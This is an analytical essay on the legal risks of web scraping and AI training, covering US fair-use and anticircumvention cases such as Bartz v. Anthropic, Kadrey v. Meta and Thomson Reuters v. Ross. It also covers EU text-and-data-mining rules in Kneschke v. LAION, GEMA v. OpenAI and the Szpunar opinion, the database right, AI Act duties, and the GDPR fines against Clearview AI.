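internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* concludes that companies may be in a stronger position to sue if their contracts say who may use the data and authorise partners to protect it. Reddit has lawyers to write such contracts and partners that want to sign them. A small home-repair forum could copy part of this approach by turning on a commercial bot detection service and adding a clause to its terms in which users authorise it. Under Judge Engelmayer's reasoning, that might support a claim. The forum would still have to pay for a lawsuit, and its bot detection might keep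 out search engines that it wants. With only robots.txt, it would have no Section 1201 claim at all.

Google presents its lawsuit as a defence of other sites' choices. Its general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), says in *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping* that Google honours sites' instructions to crawlers, while scrapers like SerpApi "give sites no choice at all". This is a serious argument, because a forum can keep Google's crawler out with two lines in robots.txt, but if it wants to appear in Google's results, it has no similar way to keep those results out of SerpApi's product.

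Techdirt's *Google Built Its Empire Scraping The Web* (2025) objects that Google built its business by copying other people's pages. SerpApi makes the same charge and told the court, "When Google scrapes, it does not circumvent. Neither does SerpApi." The comparison is weak on the facts alleged, because Google's crawler identifies itself while SerpApi allegedly disguises its searches. Even Techdirt's Mike Masnick, who opposes the lawsuit, has called SerpApi's behaviour "sketchy", according to Novaknown.

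Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, accuses Google of trying to deny others the method it used itself. The charge is stronger as a complaint about competition. Google built its index before sites had modern bot detection, while a new search engine or AI company has to deal with these systems, including Google's own. If courts treat them as copyright locks, a company that tries to catch up by scraping risks statutory damages that Google never faced.

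Newcomers also have few ways to buy Google's results from Google. Novaknown reports that one of Google's search APIs allows at most 10,000 queries a day, no longer accepts new customers and will close on January 1, 2027, while another is open only to selected partners. SerpApi charges more than Google's $5 per thousand searches, but it sells them in volumes that Google will not. Its customers include Nvidia, Uber and Adobe, so large companies as well as start-ups would lose if Google won.

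Google can also restrict scraping without a court's help. In September 2025 it stopped letting tools request 100 results at once, so they had to send ten requests instead of one. Semrush, which sells search-ranking tools, said this made complete results ten times as expensive to collect, according to PPC Land. Schwartz writes that Google now seems to be stopping many scrapers by other technical means. SerpApi's two wins do not require Google to answer its searches, unlike the court order that required LinkedIn to let hiQ keep scraping.

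## Bartz v. Anthropic and the fair use rulings: whether the way a copy was obtained matters

A developer that breaks no digital lock still copies every page it collects, so it may have to rely on fair use if the authors sue. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled two days apart on whether fair use covers training a language model on books without permission. Anthropic and Meta both won on training, but both had downloaded the books from pirate sites, and the judges disagreed about how much that mattered. The answer matters to web scrapers because they may also collect text in ways its owners have tried to forbid.

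The four fair use factors are the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Courts favour "transformative" uses under the first factor, meaning uses that give the work a new purpose or character. They protect novels more than factual works under the second.

### Three kinds of copy in Bartz v. Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In early 2021, an Anthropic cofounder had downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. The company later took at least seven million more copies from two pirate libraries. In 2024 it hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project and spent many millions of dollars on print books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

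Judge William Alsup, who had rejected X's claims over copied posts a year earlier, heard the case. In his *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), he applied the four fair use factors separately to the copies Anthropic used for training, the scans of books it had bought, and the pirated books it kept in a permanent library.

| Factor | Training copies | Scans of bought books | Pirated library |
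|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Favours fair use: the model writes new text | Favours fair use: a digital copy replaced a paper one | Against: the library substituted for buying books |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | Favours fair use: training needs vast amounts of text, and readers received none of the copies | Favours fair use: replacing a book means copying all of it | Against: Anthropic had no right to any copy |
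| Market effect | Favours fair use: the copies did not replace the books | Neutral | Against: each copy displaced demand for a book |
| Conclusion | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Judge Alsup compared training to the way people read books and then write their own. He assumed the models had memorised the authors' books, but the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy. He said the case would be different if Claude had given users such copies.

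Anthropic argued that the pirated library was just a step towards training. The judge disagreed, because the company had kept books "forever" even after deciding not to train on them. Without deciding the point, he also doubted that any developer could justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the copy immediately and then deleted it. Pirating the books therefore made the library unlawful but not the training, even though Anthropic had trained on some of them.

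### What the settlement cost

Judge Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated library, and a month later he let the authors sue on behalf of other copyright owners of the pirated books. US law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 per infringed work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion in September 2025, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026).

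The settlement covers about 482,000 works at roughly $3,100 each before legal fees. A jury award for the same works would have been about $360 million at the minimum of $750 per work, and over $72 billion at $150,000 per work. Anthropic had downloaded far more than 482,000 files, but many were duplicates or lacked a timely US copyright registration.

Web scraping is less likely to lead to a similar payout because these fixed damages are available only for registered works. Someone who described a boiler repair in an unregistered forum post could not claim them, but a newspaper that routinely registers its articles could.

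### Kadrey v. Meta and harm to the market

Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta on the training claim. He agreed with Judge Alsup that training is highly transformative, but thought the downloading had to be judged in light of its purpose of training Llama. He reasoned that simply calling the downloading piracy assumes the answer, because fair use determines whether the copying was unlawful.

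He thought the source was relevant. Meta's downloads could have counted against it if they had helped the pirate libraries, for example by earning them advertising revenue, but the authors had no evidence of this. The ruling did not resolve the authors' separate claim that Meta had uploaded pirated books to other people while downloading them.

The judges disagreed more sharply about market harm. The authors in *Bartz* had warned that AI would produce a flood of competing books. Judge Alsup said that teaching schoolchildren to write well would also lead to competing books, and that copyright does not protect authors from competition. Judge Chhabria called this comparison "inapt" because one person with a language model can produce countless books with very little effort. He thought this "market dilution" would often defeat a fair use defence. Meta still won the case before him because the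 thirteen authors had barely raised the argument and had no evidence that it applied to their books.

His theory could matter a great deal for public web data. He expected novels by famous authors to suffer little, but thought a model able to report current events might greatly harm the market for print news. He gave gardening books as another example. A publisher of home-repair guides could make the same argument, since a chatbot can explain how to fix a boiler. The woman on the forum would find that argument harder to make because she was not selling her post.

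### Thomson Reuters v. Ross: when the developer is a small rival

Ross Intelligence set out to build a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. Nobody owns copyright in US court opinions, but Thomson Reuters owns the headnotes on its legal database, Westlaw. Headnotes are short summaries of the points of law in each case. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*, Thomson Reuters argued that Ross got the material through a contractor after failing to get a licence.

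The contractor, LegalEase, wrote about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled by how well they answered it. The writers turned thousands of headnotes into questions, and the passages they labelled "great" were usually the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross's users never saw the headnotes.

In 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas held that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, agreed. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves wrote the opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), and called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and hoped to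 replace Westlaw. Ross's advertisements compared the two products, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters had also trained its own AI search tool on the headnotes.

The Third Circuit's decision in Thomson Reuters v. Ross was the first federal appeals ruling on fair use in AI training, but other developers can argue that their cases differ. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, points out that Ross's system did not generate text, competed more directly with the plaintiff than a chatbot does, and used headnotes, which are legal summaries that involve little creativity. The last difference should have helped Ross, since copyright protects such writing less than it protects novels. The nonprofit Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), criticises the court for protecting the headnotes at all. Ross has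 asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel "asked the wrong question" at every turn, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

The decision is a warning to start-ups that want to compete with a data holder. A small company often starts with one product for one industry, and the most useful training data may belong to the company it hopes to displace. A general chatbot competes less obviously with any one source, which makes its use of that source look more transformative. Under Judge Chhabria's theory, however, the general chatbot could have the weaker fair use defense, because it can compete with millions of works at once.

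A newcomer can still win on fair use in the Third Circuit. In April 2026, the court held that UpCodes, which runs a searchable database of building codes, had probably made fair use of technical standards it republished word for word. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, the standards had become part of the law, and their owner had not proved that UpCodes took its market.

### The cases against OpenAI

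The next major ruling is likely to come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is handling a group of lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft by authors and news publishers, including The New York Times. In September 2026, the parties asked him to decide fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on November 6. He had not ruled by mid-November.

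Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers claim infringement of 10.8 million works. If every work qualified for statutory damages, the minimum award would be $8.1 billion. At the rate Anthropic paid, the total would be about $33 billion.

Many of the works in these lawsuits are news articles, so the cases are closer to ordinary web scraping than *Bartz* or *Kadrey*. They also raise the question of pirated sources. Judge Alsup treated the acquisition of copies as a separate use. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) argues that the court should instead consider OpenAI's "unsavory sources" when it assesses market harm. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents creators and publishers, replies that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against fair use.

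### Whether an open web page is a lawful source

Neither California ruling decided whether scraping an open page counts as lawful acquisition. About two-thirds of the training data for Llama 1 and 2 came from Common Crawl, but the authors' claims against Meta did not concern that data. Judge Alsup set aside any passages that Anthropic might have copied from blog posts and book reviews, because neither side had raised them.

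Judge Alsup's reasoning suggests that an open page is much closer to a legitimate source than to a pirate library. He objected to Anthropic taking books that it "could have purchased or otherwise accessed lawfully". Open pages are free to anyone, so a scraper does not avoid paying for them. A developer that gets around a paywall, however, avoids buying a subscription.

A web page also differs from a bought book. Judge Alsup approved the scanning because Anthropic owned the books and each scan replaced a paper copy. A scraper owns no copy of the page to begin with, and the one it makes adds to the number in existence. A scraper would therefore have to rely on his ruling about training.

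That ruling might not cover an archive of scraped pages that a developer keeps indefinitely. Judge Alsup contrasted Anthropic's library with an image search engine that made thumbnails and then immediately deleted the full-size copies. A developer that stores the whole text of every page for unspecified future projects is acting more like Anthropic, although it has not displaced a sale. The developer would be safer if it could show that it needs the archive for training.

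Crawlers also pick up pirated material by accident, such as a chapter of a novel that someone has posted on a blog. Judge Alsup distinguished Anthropic's downloads from an earlier case in which Google had copied pirated images while indexing the whole web. Developers could rely on that distinction when they run a general crawler, but not when they deliberately visit a pirate library.

The rulings give even less guidance on terms of service and robots.txt. A publisher might argue that a developer that ignored them acted in bad faith. The Ninth Circuit has said that a person claiming fair use must deal fairly, but the Supreme Court has since doubted that bad faith matters. Judge Chhabria saw little reason for it to matter, because a copier's motives do not affect whether the new work will replace the original. Judge Alsup did not base his decision on bad faith, but noted that it can make an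 infringement wilful. A developer that ignores robots.txt may therefore still win on fair use. If it loses, the publisher could cite the file as evidence that the infringement was wilful and seek higher damages.

Evading a site's restrictions might also count as market harm. Sag accepts that "lawful access" may be relevant to the fourth fair use factor in some cases. A newspaper that sells access to its archive can point to a lost sale if a developer scrapes it without paying, but a site that blocks crawlers with robots.txt and sells nothing to them has no such loss.

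The US Copyright Office concluded in a May 2025 report that some AI training uses may be fair and others not, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes. The Office thought that knowingly using pirated or illegally accessed works should count against a developer but not decide the case on its own. "Illegally accessed" could include pages that a scraper reached by defeating bot detection, if courts treat that as a breach of Section 1201. It probably does not include pages that a crawler fetched just by ignoring robots.txt, since Judge Stein has held that the file does not control access. The report does not bind any court.

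### Who can afford to copy lawfully

Copying books lawfully need not be very expensive. Judge Alsup found that a developer that mixes books with other text still needs hundreds of thousands of them. If used copies cost $5 each, 500,000 would cost $2.5 million, plus scanning. A well-funded university or nonprofit could probably manage that, and the cost per book would be far less than the $3,100 per work that Anthropic paid to settle. But authors receive nothing from second-hand sales, and developers cannot acquire web pages this way.

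Lawsuits are a greater obstacle. Ross closed its service in 2021, citing the cost of the case, and lost on appeal five years later (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). Even a win would have come too late to save the product. Meta, by contrast, could afford to fight until it won, and Anthropic stayed in business after paying about 12 times what it had raised in its first large funding round.

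Anthropic also got to use the books before it paid. It downloaded Books3 and millions of other pirated books in 2021, when it was a new company, and agreed to pay after it had grown large. The settlement required it to destroy the pirated files but not the models it had already trained. A start-up that took the same risk today would know the likely cost, and its investors might not accept that cost.

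### Whether free copying prevents a licence market

Rightholders argue that developers should pay for licences, and that a licensing market cannot develop if courts let developers copy for free. Meta's conduct supports this argument. The company considered spending up to $100 million on book licences and approached several publishers, but it gave up on the negotiations after confirming that a pirate library held most of the books that some of those publishers could license.

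But Meta had also run into licensing problems that a ruling against fair use would not have solved by itself. Most publishers could not license books for AI training because individual authors held that right, and no organisation could negotiate for them all. Some publishers did not reply, and only one quoted a price. Sag argues that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. Judge Chhabria was less worried, writing that if developers need the works as much as they say, "they will figure out a way to compensate copyright holders". According to the US Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, he also rejected Meta's suggestion that making developers pay would harm the public interest.

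Even so, Judge Chhabria and Judge Alsup both refused to count lost licence fees as market harm. Chhabria objected that the argument is circular. Whenever someone copies without paying, the owner loses a licence fee, but the law should count that loss only if the copier needed permission, which is what fair use is supposed to decide. If courts counted it every time, the fourth factor would always favour the owner.

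Courts have sometimes avoided this circularity by asking whether owners already sell the kind of licence in question. In the 1990s, the Second Circuit counted lost fees against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, because publishers were already licensing photocopying. *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025) defended this kind of reasoning in support of Thomson Reuters. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, Judge Bibas had also counted the harm to Thomson Reuters's opportunities to license its data. Mills describes the Third Circuit's decision as a rule against fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging, but in the opening summary of its holding, the court mentions only direct competition and a similar purpose.

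The growing number of AI licences makes the *Texaco* approach more useful to rightholders, but they are ambiguous evidence. Sag points out that a developer may sign one to get access to data or to avoid a lawsuit. Reddit's licences, for example, include data feeds and notices of deleted posts, so their price does not show what permission to copy alone is worth.

The Copyright Office took the middle position that unlicensed training should count against a developer more where it could have bought a suitable licence than where licensing is not feasible. This would answer part of Sag's objection, because a developer would not need to find the author of every forum post. It would also help a small developer that can manage with text nobody is selling. But a company that needs news archives or professional databases would have to pay for them, and the owner might refuse to sell to a competitor.

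## Kneschke v. LAION: Europe's research exception and commercial opt-out

US courts decide case by case whether copying was fair use, after it has happened. The European Union instead wrote two exceptions for text and data mining into its 2019 copyright directive. Article 3 covers scientific research, and Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies. Robert Kneschke sued the nonprofit LAION over one stock photo, and the case produced the first German decision on how the opt-out in Article 4 applies to AI training, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025).

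### Who may mine, and who may refuse

The directive defines mining broadly, as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns or trends. Both articles require lawful access, which the law firm Hannes Snellman takes to include content freely available online.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may mine | Research organisations, libraries, museums and archives | Anyone |
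| Purpose | Scientific research | Any, including commercial |
| Can the rightholder refuse? | No, and a contract that forbids the mining is unenforceable | Yes, by reserving its rights |
| How long the miner may keep copies | As long as research needs them, with suitable security | As long as the mining needs them |

Any body whose main goal is research, university or not, can qualify as a research organisation if it is nonprofit, reinvests all its profits in research, or has a public-interest mission that the state recognises. It does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. Company funding alone does not disqualify it, and the directive's preamble lets researchers use a private partner's tools.

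Neither article lets a miner publish its copies. A university can copy a million photographs for analysis, but it needs some other permission to put them online.

A site can also block a university's crawler, even though it has no right to refuse the university access. EU law requires member states to ensure that researchers can use the exception despite technical barriers, but it does not let researchers bypass those barriers themselves. A blocked university has to ask for access.

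### One photo among billions

LAION, based in Hamburg, publishes free datasets for AI research. The one in this case has over 5.85 billion image-text pairs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. LAION took image addresses and the accompanying text from Common Crawl's archive. It downloaded each image, used software to score how well the image matched its text, and discarded the poor matches. The published dataset contains links rather than images, as Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025) notes, so anyone who wants to train a model on the images has to download them again.

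Kneschke's photo was on a stock agency's website, where anyone could see a watermarked preview. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, a clause in the site's terms and source code prohibited the use of "automated programs" for scraping or downloading. Kneschke asked the court to stop LAION from copying the photo. He objected to the copy LAION made while building the dataset, and the case did not concern model training, according to IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024).

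### Why a free dataset counted as research

The Hamburg Regional Court ruled in September 2024 that LAION's download of the photo counted as research, even though the download itself produced no new knowledge, because research includes preparatory work if the aim is to gain knowledge later. LAION had published the dataset free of charge, and researchers could use it to study AI models. Companies could use it too, but the court held that this made no difference because companies also do research. Some LAION members had jobs at AI companies, but Kneschke had not shown that any company controlled LAION and had preferential access to its results.

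Kneschke lost again in December 2025, when Hamburg's Higher Regional Court agreed that LAION could rely on the research exception because it is a noncommercial association whose purpose is AI research (*Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*). The law firm Freshfields reports that the court also accepted the general exception in Article 4, so a company that had made the same copy would apparently have won too. The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

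If preparing data counts as research, a nonprofit could describe almost any crawl as research. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more?* finds hints in several EU laws about where research ends, but no definition. The preamble to the 2022 Data Governance Act, for example, leaves out research a company does to develop or improve its products. The European Commission has proposed adding a definition of scientific research to the GDPR, and courts might use it as a guide in copyright cases too.

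### Whether a crawler has to read the terms of service

Under Article 4, a rightholder must reserve its rights "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for content online. The preamble gives metadata and a website's terms as examples of machine-readable means, although lawyers write terms for people to read.

The Regional Court did not have to decide whether the agency's clause was a valid opt-out, because nobody can opt out of Article 3. It leaned towards accepting the clause, reasoning that companies that build models to understand text can reasonably use such models to read a website's terms.

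On appeal, the Higher Regional Court held that the ordinary-language clause was not a sufficient opt-out, according to heise online's *AI Training*. The court considered what software could do in 2021, when LAION copied the photo, and Kneschke had not shown that a crawler could then have understood the clause and acted on it. A court could therefore follow this ruling and still find that the same clause is a sufficient opt-out from copying done in 2026.

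A strict rule about format would leave most of the web open to mining by default. REVERA's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works* notes that few sites have adopted TDMRep, a technical standard for opt-outs, and that most content has no opt-out in the required form. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, nevertheless argues for standardised opt-outs, because developers need to know which ones are valid. Meta funded his policy brief and would benefit if authors lost their protection by choosing the wrong format. Small developers would benefit too, since they cannot pay lawyers to interpret the terms of thousands of websites.

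Interpreting a site's terms correctly may be a bigger obstacle than the cost of having software read them. A ban on "commercial use", for instance, may or may not apply to a university that plans to give its model to companies. By contrast, if a language model could read one site's terms for a tenth of a cent, it could check all 40.2 million hosts in Common Crawl's August 2026 release for about $40,000.

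A shared signal would avoid much of this trouble. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft plan to honour a common robots.txt signal against AI training, according to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026). The signal does not cover chatbots that fetch a page to answer a user's question.

### The same photograph and three collectors

Suppose the woman from the home-repair forum posts a photograph of her boiler on her own website. Anyone can view it, but her robots.txt file disallows all crawlers. Three organisations in Germany copy the photograph anyway.

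Article 3 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets a university copy a photograph from a photographer's website to study how image models learn, even if her robots.txt file forbids it. The university can keep the copy so that other researchers can check its results. It can also publish a link to the photograph in a dataset.

Suppose a nonprofit research group copies it using money and computers from three AI companies. If the group releases its results to everyone at the same time, it is probably in the same position as the university. But if its largest funder appoints the directors and gets each dataset six months early, the group no longer qualifies under Article 3. It then has to rely on Article 4, which doesn't cover the copying because she opted out.

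A start-up that copies the photograph to train an image generator for sale also has to rely on Article 4, so it should obey her robots.txt file. If her only opt-out were the words "no bots, please" at the foot of the page, the start-up could cite the Higher Regional Court's ruling, but it would have to argue that a crawler in 2026 cannot understand those words.

If the start-up took the link from the university's dataset, it would still have to download the photograph and would need its own legal basis for that copy. It might instead use an image model that the university has already trained, but copying the model is safer than copying the photograph only if the model does not contain the photograph.

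### GEMA v. OpenAI: when the model contains the work

GEMA, which represents more than 100,000 composers, songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI in November 2024 over nine song lyrics. A year later, the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by memorising the lyrics in its models and by reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers, according to RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI*. The models gave the words of the lyrics very high probabilities, often close to 100%, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq.

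OpenAI relied on the German version of Article 4. The court said that the exception permits copying for analysis, and that a lyric that remains in the finished model no longer serves any analysis. It distinguished the first LAION ruling, which concerned the preparation of a dataset before training.

The ruling could limit what researchers can pass on to companies. If a university's model has memorised a photograph, a start-up that downloads the model may also be copying the photograph, even if the university trained the model lawfully.

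OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). The appeal was still pending on July 31, 2026, when GEMA won a second case in Munich, against the AI music company Suno. The case concerned six songs, including "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young", and Suno admitted using "Forever Young" during development. The court ordered Suno not to copy certain songs or train on them without permission, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026). The order seems to go further than the OpenAI ruling because it forbids training itself, but it applies only to those songs and was not final.

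### Like Company v. Google: the first EU opinion

The Munich court expected a Hungarian case to clarify how to interpret these rules, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Like Company, which runs news websites, had sued Google over its chatbot Gemini. Its main example was an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that when a user asked for a summary, Gemini added the dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned. In April 2025, a Budapest court referred four questions to the EU Court of Justice, two about training and two about chatbot answers.

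In his opinion of November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, recommended that they decline to answer the questions about training. There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and the press publishers' right the company relied on covers only online uses, which in his view do not include training. For completeness, he added that Article 4 generally permits training on copyrighted works (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026)).

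Some scholars think developers do not need an exception at all. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, Bonadio (2026) argues that training is not reproduction, because a model encodes statistical patterns rather than the author's expression. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) concludes that training does involve copying, but that Article 4 can cover those copies without conflicting with the normal exploitation of the works or unreasonably harming their owners.

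Szpunar attached two conditions, according to Cornelißen. Developers must not copy from obvious pirate sites or get around technical protection, and they must respect opt-outs. He accepts robots.txt as a valid opt-out. He would also accept a clause in a site's terms if current crawlers can reliably interpret it, which is close to what the Hamburg Regional Court suggested in 2024. Under the first condition, a developer that defeats bot detection could lose the exception and become liable for the copies. This could make bot detection as important in Europe as Section 1201 may make it in the United States.

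Szpunar would let chatbots repeat facts from the news. In his view, an answer may infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot got around a paywall or similar barrier to reach the article, or if the answer follows the article's wording so closely that a reader no longer needs the original. He rejected Google's argument that publishers of free articles implicitly agree to such use.

Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the opinion assumes publishers can bargain, though no competition authority has found that they can. The same criticism applies to opt-outs, because a right to refuse Google is worth less to a website that depends on Google for most of its readers.

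The opinion does not bind the judges, who are still deliberating. If they agree that the training questions are hypothetical, they may decide the case without addressing Article 4, and developers would then have to wait for another case.

### The database right

X's effort in collecting its users' posts earned it no copyright in the United States, but EU law sometimes protects such effort. A 1996 directive created a right, separate from copyright, for anyone who makes a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database. The right lasts 15 years and lets the maker stop others from extracting a substantial part of the database, even if the maker owns none of the contents.

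Articles 3 and 4 are exceptions to the database right as well as to copyright. A European home-repair forum that had invested enough in its archive to hold a database right could use robots.txt to reserve that right against commercial mining, even though its members own the posts. It could not refuse a university that mined the archive under Article 3. In the United States, the forum would need a contract or trespass claim to stop commercial mining.

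The EU Court of Justice has narrowed the database right. In 2004, in a case about British horse racing, it held that money spent on collecting existing data counts as investment in a database, but money spent on creating data does not. In 2021, in a dispute between two Latvian job sites, it added that the extraction must threaten the maker's ability to recover its investment. Only makers based in Europe hold the right, so a US platform might have to show that a European subsidiary made the investment.

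Owners have earned little from the right. Boiko (2026) finds in *Legality and Challenges of Web Scraping Databases in the European Union* that they have rarely formed collective licensing bodies and that AI developers regularly use databases while paying little or nothing.

A data holder without the right may still be able to restrict scraping through its terms of use. In a 2015 case between Ryanair and a Dutch price-comparison site, the Court of Justice held that the 1996 directive's limits on contracts do not apply to databases the directive does not protect. A European company that has invested too little to qualify for the right may therefore have more freedom to restrict scraping by contract than one that qualifies.

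### What the AI Act adds

Under copyright law, each rightholder has to discover the copying and sue. The AI Act also allows a regulator to enforce respect for opt-outs. Since August 2025, a developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs with "state-of-the-art technologies". Developers must also publish a summary of their training data, and both duties apply to open models too.

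The copyright duty applies wherever the developer trained the model, according to The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement*. The IPKat rejects the view of some lawyers that this is an attempt to apply EU law abroad. If the duty depended on where the model was trained, a company could ignore European opt-outs by training in the United States and then sell the model in Europe.

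A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail. Developers that sign its copyright chapter promise to follow robots.txt, not to get around paywalls or other technical protection, and to exclude websites that courts or public authorities have identified as persistent copyright infringers. They also agree to reduce the risk of infringing output and to accept complaints from rightholders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

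Cornelißen notes that Szpunar points rightholders to the training data summaries to check whether developers have respected their opt-outs. The summaries are poorly suited for this. Under the Commission's template, developers list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken, while small companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Kneschke might learn that a developer had scraped his agency's website, but not that it had copied his photo. The woman with the boiler probably wouldn't find her website on the list.

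The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. According to the Act's preamble, the Commission's AI Office should not check training data work by work, so a photographer who wants a ruling on one picture still has to go to court.

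### Whether companies can get data through nonprofits

LAION gave outsiders the kind of large image-text dataset that only large companies had before. OpenAI had trained CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on 400 million pairs that it kept private. Stability AI, then a young company, used LAION's data to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, which it released in 2022. Without that data, the company would have had to find and filter billions of images itself.

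Critics call this "data laundering" because Stability AI had helped pay for the dataset. They say a company that could not use the research exception itself paid a nonprofit to use it, then built a commercial product on the results. Established companies benefited too. Google trained its Imagen model partly on an earlier LAION dataset.

The law already prevents the simplest version of this, since a company that downloads images from LAION's links needs its own exception. But the nonprofit has saved the company the work of finding the images and checking their captions. A company that uses a research group's trained model may not have to download the images at all, although the Munich ruling makes using the model riskier if it has memorised any of them.

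LAION's case is weak evidence of a loophole, because the Higher Regional Court also accepted its copying under Article 4. In 2021, a company could apparently have copied Kneschke's photo without a nonprofit's help. The advantage of using a nonprofit grows as more sites opt out in a form that crawlers can read, since those opt-outs bind companies but not researchers.

LAION could reduce the problem by recording beside each link whether the site had refused commercial mining. Researchers would lose nothing, and companies could not easily claim to have missed the opt-out. Allowing only universities to use such datasets would protect photographers more fully, but start-ups would lose access while Google and Meta could keep using their own collections.

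## Clearview AI and Meta's user posts: privacy law applied to scrapers and to platforms

A developer that honours every copyright opt-out in Europe may still break the GDPR if the pages it copies contain information about identifiable people. The law covers both Clearview AI, which copied photos of faces from other companies' websites, and Meta, which trains AI models on its own users' public posts. European regulators have repeatedly fined Clearview and ordered it to stop, while Meta went ahead with training after adding safeguards.

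### Clearview AI and its unpaid fines

Clearview, a US company founded in 2017, crawls websites and social networks for photos of faces. Its software converts each face into a set of measurements. A customer, usually a police force, can upload a photo of a stranger and get back matching pictures with links to the pages they came from. The Dutch data protection regulator said in 2024 that the database held more than 30 billion photos.

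| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not obeying the first decision |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more if it did not stop |

The fines outside the UK come to about €96 million, and there is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of it. The company says that it has no office or customers in the EU and that the Dutch fine is unenforceable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, who could face personal penalties if they travel to Europe.

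The British fine is still in dispute. Clearview persuaded a tribunal in 2023 that the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had no power over it. According to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, that tribunal thought the company's activities fell within the GDPR's geographical reach but outside its subject matter. Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, which the GDPR does not regulate.

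In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal disagreed in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). It held that a private company does not escape the GDPR merely by selling to foreign governments. The GDPR covers a company outside Europe if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour, and the tribunal held that automatically collecting and sorting people's pictures for possible later use can count as monitoring. OpenAI and Google offer services in Europe, so they are covered anyway, but the ruling could matter to a foreign company that only builds datasets.

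The lower tribunal must now decide whether Clearview broke the law, according to A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO*. That decision may be delayed, because Clearview received permission in December 2025 to appeal to the Court of Appeal on the question of jurisdiction (ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025)).

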